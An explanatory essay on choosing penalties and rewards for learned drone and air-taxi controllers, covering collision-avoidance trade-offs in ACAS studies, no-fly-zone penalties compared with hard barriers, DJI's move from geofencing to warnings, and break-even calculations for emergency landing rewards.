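Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, studied the trade-off between collision risk and unnecessary manoeuvres by varying λ, the penalty for an NMAC, in a simulation. A drone flew at 30 metres per second towards a goal 1 kilometre away while an intruder flew at 60 metres per second, making small random turns. Both stayed at the same height, and coming within 500 feet of each other counted as an NMAC. The drone lost 1 point per step, 100 points the first time it left its straight course, and λ points for an NMAC. It gained 100 points for reaching the goal.

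An NMAC ended the encounter, so the drone also lost the 100 points it could have earned at the goal. If we ignore the step penalty, a deviation is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than 100 / (λ + 100). This threshold is 50 percentage points at λ = 100, about 9 at λ = 1,000, and about 0.3 at λ = 31,600, the highest value in the study. The deviation penalty applied only once, however large the detour, because Sunberg and colleagues reasoned that any departure from the plan might disrupt schedules or require a human to monitor the flight.

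They compared three ways of avoiding the intruder:

- A simple rule picked the heading closest to the goal that would keep the drone a fixed distance from the intruder, assuming the intruder flew straight on.
- An adjustable version used the same rule, but a policy optimised with λ changed the required distance during the encounter.
- A direct version optimised the drone's turns with λ, without the rule.

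They tested each version in 10,000 encounters, of which only 1,009 would have ended in an NMAC if the drone had flown straight on. They also tested each version in another 10,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in an NMAC if the drone had flown straight on. The share of this second set that still ended in an NMAC is the risk ratio, the number of NMACs with the avoidance system divided by the number without it.

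At a risk ratio of 5 per cent, the adjustable rule caused about 10 per cent fewer deviations than the fixed one. Compared with the direct version, the adjustable rule caused 18 per cent more deviations and the fixed rule 31 per cent more. Sunberg and colleagues regard the extra 18 per cent as an acceptable trade-off for a rule that regulators and operators can understand. The comparison assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that never reacts, and the tests generated random turns with the same model used to optimise the policies.

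The study also gives a practical way to choose λ. Designers decide on an acceptable risk ratio, then adjust λ until the resulting policy meets it. Sunberg and colleagues expect this to work whenever the target is attainable, but they don't prove it.

### Tuning the penalties of a learned system

The designers of ACAS Xu have to choose several small penalties as well as the large one. The system uses separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, because a combined table would take up terabytes of memory. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to handle both kinds of manoeuvre at once. An earlier network of this kind had performed worse than ACAS Xu, partly because nobody had properly tuned its penalties.

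Cone and colleagues fixed the NMAC penalty at 1 and looked for the best values, between 0 and 1, of the penalties for issuing an alert, reversing a manoeuvre and ending an alert. Without the penalty for ending an alert, the drone could avoid the reversal penalty by stopping a left turn for one step and then turning right.

Networks trained with identical penalties could behave differently, so the researchers trained three for each set of penalties, which took six hours on parallel hardware. They then ran each network through 50,000 simulated encounters, half of which would have led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without any action, and kept the best one.

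To avoid trying too many sets, they used a surrogate model, a statistical estimate of how well untested penalties would perform. After each test, the model updated its predictions and their uncertainty, and the search moved to the set with the largest expected improvement. The score compared the network's rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals with those of ACAS Xu. If R is the network's rate divided by ACAS Xu's rate, each of the three contributed

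weight × (R² − 1) / 2

to the total, and a lower total was better. Missing a target by a wide margin therefore raised the score sharply, while beating one lowered it only a little. The weights were 0.05 for NMACs, 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals. This looks like neglect of safety, but many networks had reduced NMACs simply by alerting in almost every encounter. In the set that the researchers chose, NMACs still accounted for 0.92 of the total score of 1.49, because the network had about six times as many as ACAS Xu at that stage.

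The search covered 147 sets. For the final comparison, Cone and colleagues restored a look-ahead function they had removed to speed up the tests.

| | Before tuning | After tuning | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert penalty | 0.01 | 0.0007 | – |
| Reversal penalty | 0.05 | 0.0869 | – |
| Penalty for ending an alert | 0.05 | 0.013 | – |
| NMAC rate | 0.62% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| Alert rate | 16.0% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
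| Reversal rate | 1.87% | 0.47% | 0.29% |

The alert penalty changed the most, falling by a factor of 14. It applies whenever the drone issues an action, so a 20-step manoeuvre, including the penalty for ending it, would lower the score by 0.25 before tuning and by 0.027 afterwards. Without discounting, such a manoeuvre would have to reduce the chance of an NMAC by 25 percentage points to be worthwhile under the original penalties, but by only 2.7 percentage points under the tuned ones.

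Tuning cut NMACs by 61 per cent and reversals by 75 per cent. The network still had more than twice as many NMACs as ACAS Xu and alerted slightly more often. The final comparison reused the tuning encounters, so the improvement might be smaller in new encounters. Because combined manoeuvres carried no extra penalty, the tuned network sometimes began by turning and descending at once, though Cone and colleagues would have preferred it to start with just one of the two.

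Very low alert penalties gave unreliable results. With a penalty of about 0.0001, one of the three networks alerted in 42 per cent of encounters and the other two in almost all of them. The search kept returning to such values because it treated the variation between networks as uncertainty to explore. The researchers eventually chose some of the sets by hand. They also suspect that the training encounters made the networks overcautious, since about 40 per cent of those encounters would have ended in an NMAC without action, far more than in normal traffic.

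### Should a collision have a finite penalty?

Some people may object to giving a collision any finite penalty. If a near mid-air collision (NMAC) counts 1,000 times as much as an alert, a policy that causes one more NMAC but prevents 1,001 alerts gets a higher score. The operator benefits from the undisturbed flights, while the people in the other aircraft share the risk without having agreed to that trade-off.

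If every action leaves some chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), an infinite penalty gives them all an infinitely bad average score, so the computer cannot choose between them. Designers could instead always put safety first and count alerts only to break ties. The aircraft would then manoeuvre for any reduction in risk, however small, much as Cone and colleagues' networks did when the penalty for an alert was close to zero. With a pilot on board, this could make flying less safe, because frequent needless alerts cause fatigue and distrust.

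Hand-written rules also have this problem. Suppose a rule triggers an alert once the alert would lower the chance of an NMAC by 1 in 500. This threshold makes one NMAC equivalent to 500 alerts, even if nobody chose that number. In another situation, the same rule might imply a ratio of 5,000. Removing ten alerts there and adding nine in the first situation would then reduce both alerts and NMACs. The fixed distance in Sunberg and colleagues' study is inconsistent in this way, which would explain why it caused more deviations than the adjustable distance for the same risk.

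Regulators usually set a limit on risk instead of a penalty. The speed-change study reports that, for systems equivalent to TCAS, the International Civil Aviation Organization limits the risk ratio to 0.18 against aircraft without such a system and 0.04 against aircraft with one. These limits allow some NMACs, so a designer who adjusts λ to meet them gets a finite penalty. If intruders start to turn more sharply, a system with that same penalty may become riskier, and designers who must meet a fixed limit would then have to find a new penalty.

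A finite penalty is therefore hard to avoid, but the objection is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of how bad a collision is. In Cone and colleagues' final set, an NMAC is penalised about 1,430 times as heavily as one step of an alert. That ratio came from a search for performance close to ACAS Xu's, not from an estimate of harm, and it is acceptable only if the resulting risk is acceptable.

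### Approval for real aircraft

Reaching an acceptable balance for ACAS X took 15 months of repeated simulation and adjustment. The balance had to satisfy regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Katz and Moss's review describes methods for inferring the balance such groups want from the preferences they express. Developers of ACAS Xa then flew 279 scripted encounters, followed by a nine-month trial across the United States, which led to further changes. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the requirements together with the logic as computer code. Aviation authorities approve the equipment and its installation on each type of aircraft. In service, the system broadcasts every alert so researchers and regulators can look for problems.

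According to the review, the move from explicit rules to a table of optimised numbers was a major step for regulators. The review expects neural networks to need new approval processes and warns that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning are often brittle. A learned drone controller would therefore be harder to get approved than ACAS X was.

RTCA has published standards for the drone versions, ACAS Xu in 2020 and ACAS sXu (DO-396) in 2022. In *New Publication* (2024), the European body EUROCAE announced a report on whether ACAS sXu could work in the European Union, including in U-space, which is airspace with digital traffic services for drones.

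Practical use is less advanced. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites FAA officials as saying that adapting ACAS for drones flying beyond their operators' sight was in its early stages. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights. Most relied on position broadcasts from other aircraft, which don't reveal aircraft that aren't broadcasting. The FAA's general rule for these flights was still a proposal in February 2026.

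Companies have begun testing the algorithms on drones. Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes flights with a system that uses ACAS X to generate avoidance manoeuvres and runs on a computer small enough for small drones. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* that the FAA was still paying for research in this area in October 2026. For encounters between two drones, the current ASTM standard defines how to measure the risk but leaves the acceptable level to future work, so it gives designers no limit to use when setting the penalty.

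## No-fly zones: a price for entry or a barrier

A no-fly zone, unlike another aircraft, usually stays in place and has a mapped border. Designers can therefore penalise crossing the border, as ACAS X penalises near collisions, or install software that prevents it. The penalty can take several forms, and each favours a different way of flying.

| Rule | What the drone loses | What the rule favours |
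|---|---|---|
| Per-step penalty | A fixed amount for every step inside | Crossing fast, and where the zone is narrow |
| Entry penalty | A fixed amount on crossing the border | Staying out or, once inside, taking the most convenient route |
| Depth penalty | An amount per step that grows with the distance from the border | Keeping near the edge |
| Ending the episode | All the reward still to come, plus any fixed penalty | Staying out, with no practice in leaving |
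| Blocking the move | Nothing, or a small amount for the attempt | Staying out, if the map and the position are right |

An entry penalty is the same for a drone that a gust carries over the border for one second as for one that flies through the middle of the zone. Once the drone is inside, the penalty gives it no further reason to leave. If the penalty applies at every entry, a drone that drifts back and forth across the border can lose more reward than one that enters and stays.

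### The detour calculation

Suppose a zone lies across the delivery drone's direct route. Flying through it takes 10 steps, flying round it adds 60 steps to the journey, and each step now costs 0.1 points. The detour then lowers the score by 6 points. Ten steps inside the zone lower it by ten times the per-step penalty, so with any penalty below 0.6 the drone scores higher by trespassing. In general:

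break-even penalty per step = step cost × extra steps on the detour / steps inside

| Zone on the direct route | Steps inside | Extra steps on the detour | Break-even penalty per step | Break-even entry penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to fly round | 10 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| The example above | 10 | 60 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Very wide | 10 | 300 | 3 | 30 |
| Long and thin, such as a railway | 2 | 300 | 15 | 30 |

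The railway needs the highest penalty per step, although the drone would spend only two seconds above it. A designer who uses the same per-step penalty for every zone has to set it high enough for the thinnest, longest zone. The required size of an entry penalty depends only on the length of the detour.

Compact zones are much easier to protect. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) uses a simulated aircraft, not a drone, that must fly 39 nautical miles south with a circular no-fly zone 10 miles wide in the middle of its route. The shortest detour is only about 1.3 miles longer than the straight line. Raising the per-mile flight penalty by 13 per cent inside the zone would be enough to make the detour the better choice.

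The formula leaves out the arrival bonus, which can matter more than the step cost when the drone discounts later rewards. Suppose the garden lies just beyond the zone in the 60-step example, so the drone delivers on its 10th step if it flies straight through and on its 70th if it goes round. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 50, the delay lowers the value of the bonus by about 21 points, and the extra steps subtract about 4 more. The break-even penalty rises from 0.6 to about 2.6 per step. If the garden lies inside the zone, there is no detour, and the penalty has to outweigh the whole value of the delivery to keep the drone out.

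The break-even penalty also depends on speed. If the drone normally cruises at half its top speed to save its battery, it can cross the zone at top speed in 5 steps. Going round would then take 65 steps longer, and without discounting the break-even penalty rises to 65 × 0.1 / 5 = 1.3, ignoring the extra energy used at top speed. A per-step penalty calculated at cruising speed may therefore be too small.

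### Penalties that grow with depth

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Services in Multi-UAV Networks with No-Fly Zone and User Mobility*, simulated drones that act as flying base stations for people on the ground. When a user walks into a no-fly zone, the drone should come close to the border to keep the connection, but it must not cross. The zones are circles with a radius of 30 metres, and the penalty for each one-second step inside is

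zone penalty = 30 × (depth in metres)²

At a depth of x metres inside the zone, the drone loses 30x² points per step, which is 30 points at 1 metre, 3,000 at 10 metres and 27,000 at the centre. The penalty is zero at the border and rises very slowly at first, so the drone can still gain by entering slightly when something valuable lies further in. Suppose each metre closer to the user is worth 6 points per step. The drone then scores best 10 centimetres inside the zone, where it gains 0.6 points and loses 0.3. A weight of 300 instead of 30 would reduce this depth to 1 centimetre, but the drone would still enter. Adding a fixed penalty of more than 0.3 points for each step inside would remove the incentive, because 0.3 is the most the drone can gain there after the depth penalty.

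Li and colleagues also add an approach reward. It applies when a drone serves a user inside a zone and flies within 10 metres of the border, on the permitted side:

approach reward = e^(−0.3 × (10 − distance to the border))

Despite its name, this reward peaks at 1 at the outer edge of the 10-metre band and falls to 0.05 at the border. It encourages the drone to enter the band but discourages it from going closer to the border, while the better connection gives it a reason to do so.

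Whether these penalties are large depends on the data rate, which makes up the rest of the reward. The drones have a bandwidth of 10 million hertz, so at one bit per second per hertz a single user's link carries 10 million bits per second. Even the penalty at the centre of a zone is trivial if the reward measures the data rate in bits, but it overwhelms everything else if the unit is megabits. The printed formula also adds up the squared distances between every drone and every zone. Read literally, it would add another 1.2 million points to the penalty for one drone's trespass because a second drone was flying 200 metres outside the zone, though the sum presumably covers only the trespassing drones.

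A drone can also cross part of a zone between two checks. At the top speed of 20 metres per second, with one check per second, it could cut up to 1.7 metres into one of these circles and still be outside it at every check. Li and colleagues prevent this by dividing each second into shorter intervals and checking the position at each one.

With 3 drones and 15 users, the plotted flight paths run along the borders of the no-fly zones and stay outside them. More or larger zones lowered the total data rate because the drones had to serve users from worse positions. Li and colleagues don't report the number of violations, so the plots show that the drones can learn to stay outside the zones but not how reliably they do.

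A depth penalty also has to increase as the drone goes deeper into the zone. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) penalises a drone for flying within a set radius of a moving obstacle. The penalty equals the drone's distance from the obstacle divided by that radius. As printed, the drone loses a full point at the edge and nothing at the centre, so this term favours flying towards the obstacle.

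### Ending the flight at the border

Some designers treat leaving the permitted airspace like a collision. In *Navigation in a Three-Dimensional Urban Flow using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), either event brings a fixed penalty and ends the episode. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), a drone in a forest gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 50 for a collision and loses 20 for leaving the safety boundary, for example by flying too high.

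Under these penalties, a drone that can avoid a tree only by climbing past the height limit scores 30 points higher if it climbs than if it hits the tree. That is sensible over an empty forest, but less so if the airspace above belongs to an airport.

As with a crash, most of the lost reward usually comes from ending the episode rather than from the stated penalty. Ending every flight at the border also means the drone never practises getting out of a zone, so its behaviour inside one is unpredictable.

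### Blocking the move

The clearest early example of a barrier comes from Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2020), in *UAV Coverage Path Planning under Varying Power Constraints using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated drone photographs an area from above, moving from cell to cell on a grid. Between the learned policy and the motors sits a safety controller, a hand-written program that checks every move:

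1. The policy proposes to fly north, east, south or west, or to land.
2. The controller compares the proposal with the map. It rejects any move into a no-fly zone and any landing outside the landing areas.
3. The drone carries out an accepted move. After a rejected one it stays where it is.
4. In both cases the drone uses one unit of its movement budget, because hovering takes energy too, and pays a small movement penalty. After a rejection it also pays a safety penalty.

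The controller rejects any move into a no-fly zone, so the safety penalty applies only to the attempt, and its size doesn't affect whether the drone stays out. The penalty only trains the policy to avoid these rejected moves, which waste battery. On one of the three test maps, part of the target area lay inside a no-fly zone, and the drone had to photograph it from the neighbouring cells.

The same experiment shows how a barrier compares with a penalty. The drone also had to land before its budget ran out, but the controller did not enforce this rule, and a drone that failed to land lost points for a crash instead. Across all starting positions and budgets, the drone failed to land in 0.2 to 1.7 per cent of flights, depending on the map. It never entered a no-fly zone, because the controller had the exact map and position and made entry impossible. *Multi-UAV Path Planning for Wireless Data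 Harvesting with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses the same kind of controller for several drones, explains the difference. The controller can keep a drone out of a zone by checking the next cell, but getting it home in time requires planning a whole route, which the controller cannot do.

*Learning to Recharge* (2023) closes part of this gap. Before the drone chooses a move, a program sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero, so no penalty for proposing them is needed. The strictest version also calculates the distance from every cell to the nearest landing area by a route that avoids no-fly zones, and removes any move that would leave the drone unable to get back. This makes the requirement to land in time a barrier as well, as long as the map and the energy use per step are known in advance.

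### Putting the aircraft back

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so a rejected move has to be replaced with another manoeuvre. In *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Theile, Zapata Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) simulated an aircraft that flies at 20 metres per second and chooses a new curve every five seconds. The maps are up to 2 kilometres wide and contain 20 no-fly zones. One neural network is trained beforehand to narrow the choice to curves that avoid the zones and respect the aircraft's turning limit, and another picks the best of these. The first network has learned the rules only approximately, so it still allows some forbidden curves.

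After a violation, the simulator returns the aircraft to its position before the curve and subtracts the energy it would have used on its tightest permitted turn. Level flight takes 165 watts and the tightest turn 221, so the aircraft loses about 1,100 joules, compared with 825 for five seconds of level flight. Because it loses as much energy as the most demanding legal curve would use and makes no progress, a violation is never the better choice as long as a legal curve exists. The designers therefore don't need to tune the penalty to the length of the detour.

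The reset also keeps the aircraft from using a violation to end its flight. Its reward consists only of penalties for energy use and a single bonus for finishing, so an aircraft that doesn't expect to finish would gain by trespassing if that ended the episode, like the delivery drone stuck in a headwind. After several resets in a row, the simulator restarts the flight without marking the last state as a true ending. The learning algorithm would normally count everything after an ending as zero, but here it still includes its estimate of the penalties to come.

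This solution works only in the simulator, because a real aircraft can't be reset to where it was five seconds ago. Outside training, the network would need a safe fallback manoeuvre, such as a circle already known to be clear. The study also assumes an autopilot that follows every curve perfectly.

### A zone that appears in mid-flight

Authorities can close airspace at short notice, such as around a fire. Suppose a new zone takes effect while the delivery drone is inside it, several steps from the nearest border. A per-step penalty gives the drone a reason to leave quickly, and a depth penalty gives it a reason to head for the nearest edge. An entry penalty does neither, because the drone never crossed the border. If the designer applies the entry penalty at the moment of closure, the drone loses the same points whatever it does next, so it still has no reason to change course.

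Barriers fail when a drone is already inside a zone. The 2020 safety controller rejects every move that ends inside a zone, so a drone in the middle of one cannot move, even towards the exit. The controller also rejects landing, so the drone hovers until its battery is empty. The fixed-wing aircraft has the same problem, because every curve it could choose begins inside the zone. Both studies avoid this case by keeping the zones fixed during a flight.

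*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a newer design with a similar gap. A program works out which positions the drone could reach after each action and hands control to a backup controller if any of them is unsafe. One of its checks assumes that the drone is already in a safe position. This holds if the program has run since take-off, because it would never have let the drone into an unsafe position, but the assumption fails if a new no-fly zone appears around the drone.

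A drone that is already inside a zone needs a separate rule that accepts any move bringing it closer to the border. The policy also needs the current zones as inputs, and training flights in which zones appear without warning. Otherwise, even a well-chosen penalty comes too late for the policy to learn from it.

### Uncertain positions at the border

A drone's position estimate may be wrong by several metres. Suppose the error perpendicular to the border has a standard deviation of 3 metres. When the estimate puts the drone on the border, the drone is actually inside the zone half the time. At a per-step penalty of 0.6, it loses 0.3 points per step on average. The average loss falls to 0.095 if the estimated position is 3 metres outside, and to 0.014 at 6 metres. The penalty therefore creates a margin by itself, provided the simulator applies it to the drone's true position while the policy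 receives only the estimate.

An entry penalty works less well here if the designer bases it on the drone's estimated position, which can jump back and forth across the zone boundary several times while the drone flies parallel to it. Each jump may count as a new entry.

A barrier can only act on the drone's estimated position, so it cannot guarantee that the real position stays outside the zone. Designers can compensate by enlarging every zone. In this example, keeping the chance of being inside at any given moment below 1 in 1,000 requires a margin of 9.3 metres. But enlarged zones can close a legal passage, since two zones 18 metres apart would now overlap. With a penalty instead of a barrier, the drone could still use the passage and would incur a small average penalty. Whether the risk of entering a zone is acceptable depends on what is inside it, and the reward function reflects this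 only if the designer gives different zones different penalties.

### When the only safe landing site is inside

Suppose the delivery drone's battery is failing. It can land in an empty car park five steps inside a no-fly zone, or it can crash into the trees outside. The flight ends either way, so the drone has no future reward to lose, and crashing subtracts only the crash penalty of 10 points. With the per-step penalty of 0.6 from the simple detour calculation, the drone loses 3 points by landing in the car park, so it lands there. With the penalty of 2.6 needed once discounting and the arrival bonus are included, it would lose about 13 points by landing, so it scores higher by crashing.

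A penalty large enough to protect the zone during normal flight can therefore be too large in an emergency. The designer can raise the crash penalty, raise the reward for a safe landing, or lower the zone penalty when the drone's sensors detect a failure. If the long railway from the table needs a penalty of 15 points per step, five steps inside add up to 75 points, and the crash penalty has to be greater than 75.

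A barrier allows no such comparison. The 2020 study allows no landing areas inside no-fly zones, so this emergency cannot arise there. If it arose in real life, the controller would block the way to the car park, and the drone would hover until it fell. The barrier therefore needs an exception. Using a distance map like the one in *Learning to Recharge*, the controller could open the zone only when the drone no longer has enough energy to reach any landing site outside it. Someone would still have to decide which zones must stay closed even then, such as the approach to a busy runway.

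### What drones on sale do

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, has moved from blocking drones to warning pilots. In 2013 it introduced geofencing, which compares a drone's satellite position with a map of closed areas. Its drones would warn the pilot and would not enter restricted airspace, and temporary closures, such as those around stadiums, would be added to the map (Fortune, 2015). On 13 January 2025, according to DJI, the former no-fly zones in the United States became "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on FAA data. The app now alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. DJI had begun making similar changes in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024.

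DJI gave its reasons in a second statement. Regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing. The company's old zones did not always match the FAA's. Pilots who could get instant permission from the FAA still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to unlock the drone, which delayed police and rescue flights. This last complaint illustrates the barrier's weakness, which is that the software could not distinguish a permitted flight from a forbidden one.

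DJI reported no evidence of increased risk after the European change, but it published no figures and has an interest in the answer. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) points out that pilots can bypass the new warning and mentions an unauthorised DJI drone that had just collided with a firefighting aircraft. One collision is not enough to tell whether blocking works better than warning, and neither DJI nor the article compares violations before and after the change.

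European rules also centre on warnings. EU countries define geographical zones. Some close the airspace completely, while others, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, allow drones with permission or even relax the usual limits. Under *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020), an annex to the EU's drone rules, small drones of class C1 must fly with an active and up-to-date geo-awareness function. The technical standard for this function, part of CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), requires it to detect a possible breach and alert the remote pilot. Geofencing that stops the drone remains optional, but that may change. According to *EC Press Conference* (benpantrey, 2026), a blogger's notes on the launch of the EU's drone security plan, better zone data should also prepare for future geofencing.

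An alert is of little use to a learned policy that flies without a pilot watching, so its designers would have to connect the zone data to the policy or to a safety controller. Those data are incomplete. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness* reports that DJI's class-labelled drones have relied only on official national maps since January 2026, when these became fully available. But Unmanned Airspace's *Just eleven European countries publish UAS geo zone information in correct format* cites a survey by DroneTrake, a company that serves drone operators, which found that in September 2026 only 11 of about 30 countries published a file in the agreed format and let others build it into their products. Four published a file but restricted its use, and 14 published none. Ireland is among the 11, but in *UAS Geographical Zones* the Irish authority, IAA, labels its file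 "REFERENCE ONLY, NOT TO BE USED FOR NAVIGATION" and tells pilots to check temporary notices before each flight. A controller that relies on such a file can block permitted moves or allow prohibited ones.

The United States may soon have more no-fly zones. In May, the FAA (2026) proposed letting owners of certain sites apply to restrict drone flights around them, and it later extended the public comment period. DroneXL (2026) describes two levels of restriction: a standard one with a narrow set of exceptions and a stricter one for sensitive sites. Power stations, refineries, railway facilities and state prisons could qualify. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Proposes No-Fly Zones for Drones Near Key Facilities*, drones with permission to enter would have to broadcast their identity, give notice and cross "in the shortest practicable time".

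That last condition resembles a per-step penalty, which also favours a fast crossing, but it applies only to drones that are allowed to enter. A single number cannot encode both the entry rule and the preference for a fast crossing. One workable combination is a controller that blocks drones without permission and a per-step penalty for drones that have it. Permission would be an input that can change during the flight.

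## Rewards for landing when the battery or a sensor fails

A drone with a failing battery may still reach its destination, or it may have to land at a closer site, at its starting point or on the ground below. The landing reward sets how many points each of these outcomes is worth. In the example of the car park inside a no-fly zone, raising this reward was one way to make a safe landing score higher than a crash.

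### What a landing reward has to depend on

If the delivery drone earned 50 points for landing anywhere, it would score best by landing right after take-off. The reward therefore has to depend on where the drone lands and under what circumstances.

| Factor | Example | What happens if the reward ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone lands | The garden, a depot, a road | The drone lands wherever it happens to be |
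| How much energy is left | Enough for 200 metres or for 2 kilometres | The drone diverts too early or too late |
| Whether continuing was still safe | A healthy battery or a failing one | A healthy drone scores as well for turning back as a failing one |
| Who is underneath | An empty field or a playground | The drone picks the nearest flat ground, however crowded |

How the drone touches down matters as well as where. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026) gives a bonus at first contact with the deck. The contact counts as good only if the drone closes on the deck at no more than 0.25 metres per second, lands within 20 centimetres of the target point and tilts by at most 12 degrees. The bonus grows as the drone lands further inside these limits, and any ending other than a touchdown brings a heavy penalty. For real flights,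 the speed limit is raised to 0.5 metres per second.

*UAV Trajectory and Bandwidth Allocation for Efficient Data Collection* (2026) uses two battery penalties. Once the battery falls below a threshold, the drone loses points according to its distance from the landing zone. If the battery runs out in the air, the drone loses a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to that distance. A drone that can no longer get back therefore scores higher if it falls closer to the landing zone, which makes sense over farmland but not if the landing zone is next to a busy street. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) calculates the energy needed for a straight flight back to base, with no reserve for a headwind or a detour. It counts the mission as failed if a drone cannot return, even when the drones have finished every task.

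Regulators already have a scale for the risk drones pose to people on the ground. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes SORA, a method that rates this risk. For a drone less than a metre across, the ratings run from 1, over ground the operator controls, to 8. Operators can lower the rating by reducing the number of people at risk, softening the impact or having an emergency plan. Autonomous landing can count as part of that plan, depending on national law.

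Reward functions tend to be cruder. *SafeSwarm* (2025), which trains simulated drones to land in dense crowds, applies the same penalty for hitting any obstacle, plus a penalty for flying fast near obstacles and landing pads. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), which concerns sudden landings after an alarm, calls a landing safe if the ground is flat and free of people and obstacles. A yes-or-no definition can't rank the options when every place within reach has somebody in it, so the reward function then needs a penalty that grows with the number of people the drone might hit.

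### A reward for air taxis over New York

*Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Young, 2024), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and NASA, includes all four factors in its reward. It simulates air taxis rather than small drones, with up to 100 flying at once between 29 landing sites, called vertiports, along existing helicopter routes in New York City. In training, each aircraft starts with 20 to 250 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which lasts between 2 and 41 minutes on average, and its battery may fail at random. A learned agent in each aircraft can turn it by 1 or 5 degrees, keep it on its current course or send it back to its planned route.

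| Event | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | Adds 1.0 |
| Reaching another vertiport | Adds 0.5 |
| Returning to the departure vertiport | Adds 0.5, or subtracts a small amount if the destination was safely reachable |
| Running out of energy | Subtracts 2.0, plus a penalty for people underneath |
| Flying with less than 90 kWh | Subtracts 0.0015 per step |
| Flying within 1 km of the centre of a hazard | Subtracts 0.12, or 0.24 if the flight ends there |
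| Changing heading | Subtracts 0.001 |
| Every step | Subtracts at most 0.0001 |

A hazard here is either a no-fly zone or an area where the aircraft may lose the ability to navigate, which Alvarez and colleagues call loss of control.

Suppose an aircraft is certain to reach another vertiport but might run out of energy on the way to its destination. If q is its chance of arriving, continuing is worth q × 1 − (1 − q) × 2 points on average, and diverting is worth 0.5. Ignoring the small terms, continuing scores higher only if q exceeds 2.5 / 3, or 83 per cent. In general:

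break-even chance of arrival = (alternative reward + empty-battery penalty) / (destination reward + empty-battery penalty)

| Empty-battery penalty | Break-even chance of arrival | Highest risk of running out that the aircraft accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 1 in 6 |
| 20 | 97.6% | 1 in 42 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 1 in 402 |

With the penalty that Alvarez and colleagues chose, the best policy allows almost a one-in-six risk of the aircraft falling on a city in order to gain half a point, which few regulators would accept. The designer could raise the penalty from 2 to 20, or instead raise the reward for an alternative vertiport to 0.93, which produces the same risk threshold. But with the second change, a healthy aircraft would lose only 0.07 points by stopping short of its destination, so passengers could end up at the wrong vertiport for very little reason.

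If the aircraft might not reach the alternative vertiport either, the threshold falls in proportion to its chance of getting there. An aircraft with a 90 per cent chance of reaching the alternative should continue if its chance of reaching the destination exceeds 75 per cent. If the two chances are equal, it should always continue.

The small terms can add up. If each step lasts five simulated seconds, as the paper appears to mean, an aircraft with less than 90 kWh loses 0.018 points per minute. If the destination is ten minutes further away than the alternative, this penalty raises the threshold from 83 to 89 per cent. Discounting could have a much larger effect. With five-second steps and γ = 0.99, an arrival six minutes away is worth slightly less than half a point now, so even a healthy aircraft would score higher by landing immediately at any vertiport it was passing. The landing rewards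 keep their intended order only if the discount factor is closer to 1.

### People underneath, hazards and turning back

When an aircraft runs out of energy, the simulator calculates where it would fall and looks up how many people are likely to be there at that time of day. The penalty depends on p, the chance of casualties multiplied by the share of people affected. As printed, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. If its two minus signs are meant to be plus signs, it becomes

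population penalty = ln(1 + 1,000p) / ln(1,001)

This rises quickly from 0 to 0.10 at p = 0.001 and 0.35 at p = 0.01, then more slowly to its maximum of 1. A fall onto the most crowded street in New York therefore subtracts 3 points, compared with 2 for a fall into the river. If the aircraft were certain to hit a crowd when it ran out of energy, the break-even chance of arrival would rise only from 83.3 to 87.5 per cent.

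Losing control subtracts only 0.24 points, about an eighth of the empty-battery penalty, and doesn't trigger the population penalty. If loss of control were the only danger, continuing would score higher than diverting whenever the chance of arrival exceeded 60 per cent. The penalty for time spent in the hazard discourages flying through it. An air taxi flying through the middle of a hazard at 150 knots would be within a kilometre of its centre for about five steps and lose 0.6 points, assuming the penalty applies at every step. Even if nothing went wrong, it would score a net 0.4 points for arriving, less than for diverting.

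The rule for turning back is the only part of the reward that depends on whether the aircraft could have continued safely. If the aircraft had enough energy to fly directly to its destination and a hazard-free route, returning subtracts its remaining energy in kWh divided by 1,000. An aircraft that turns back with 200 kWh loses 0.2 points instead of gaining 0.5. This discourages pointless returns, but the test doesn't require any reserve energy. Suppose an aircraft has 60 kWh left, enough for 11 minutes, and the direct flight takes 10. Because its battery might fail, it has only an 80 per cent chance of arriving. Continuing is then worth 0.4 points on average and diverting to another vertiport 0.5, while returning is worth −0.06, even if the departure vertiport is the closest and safest. A test that required an 83 per cent chance of arrival would be consistent with the reward's other values.

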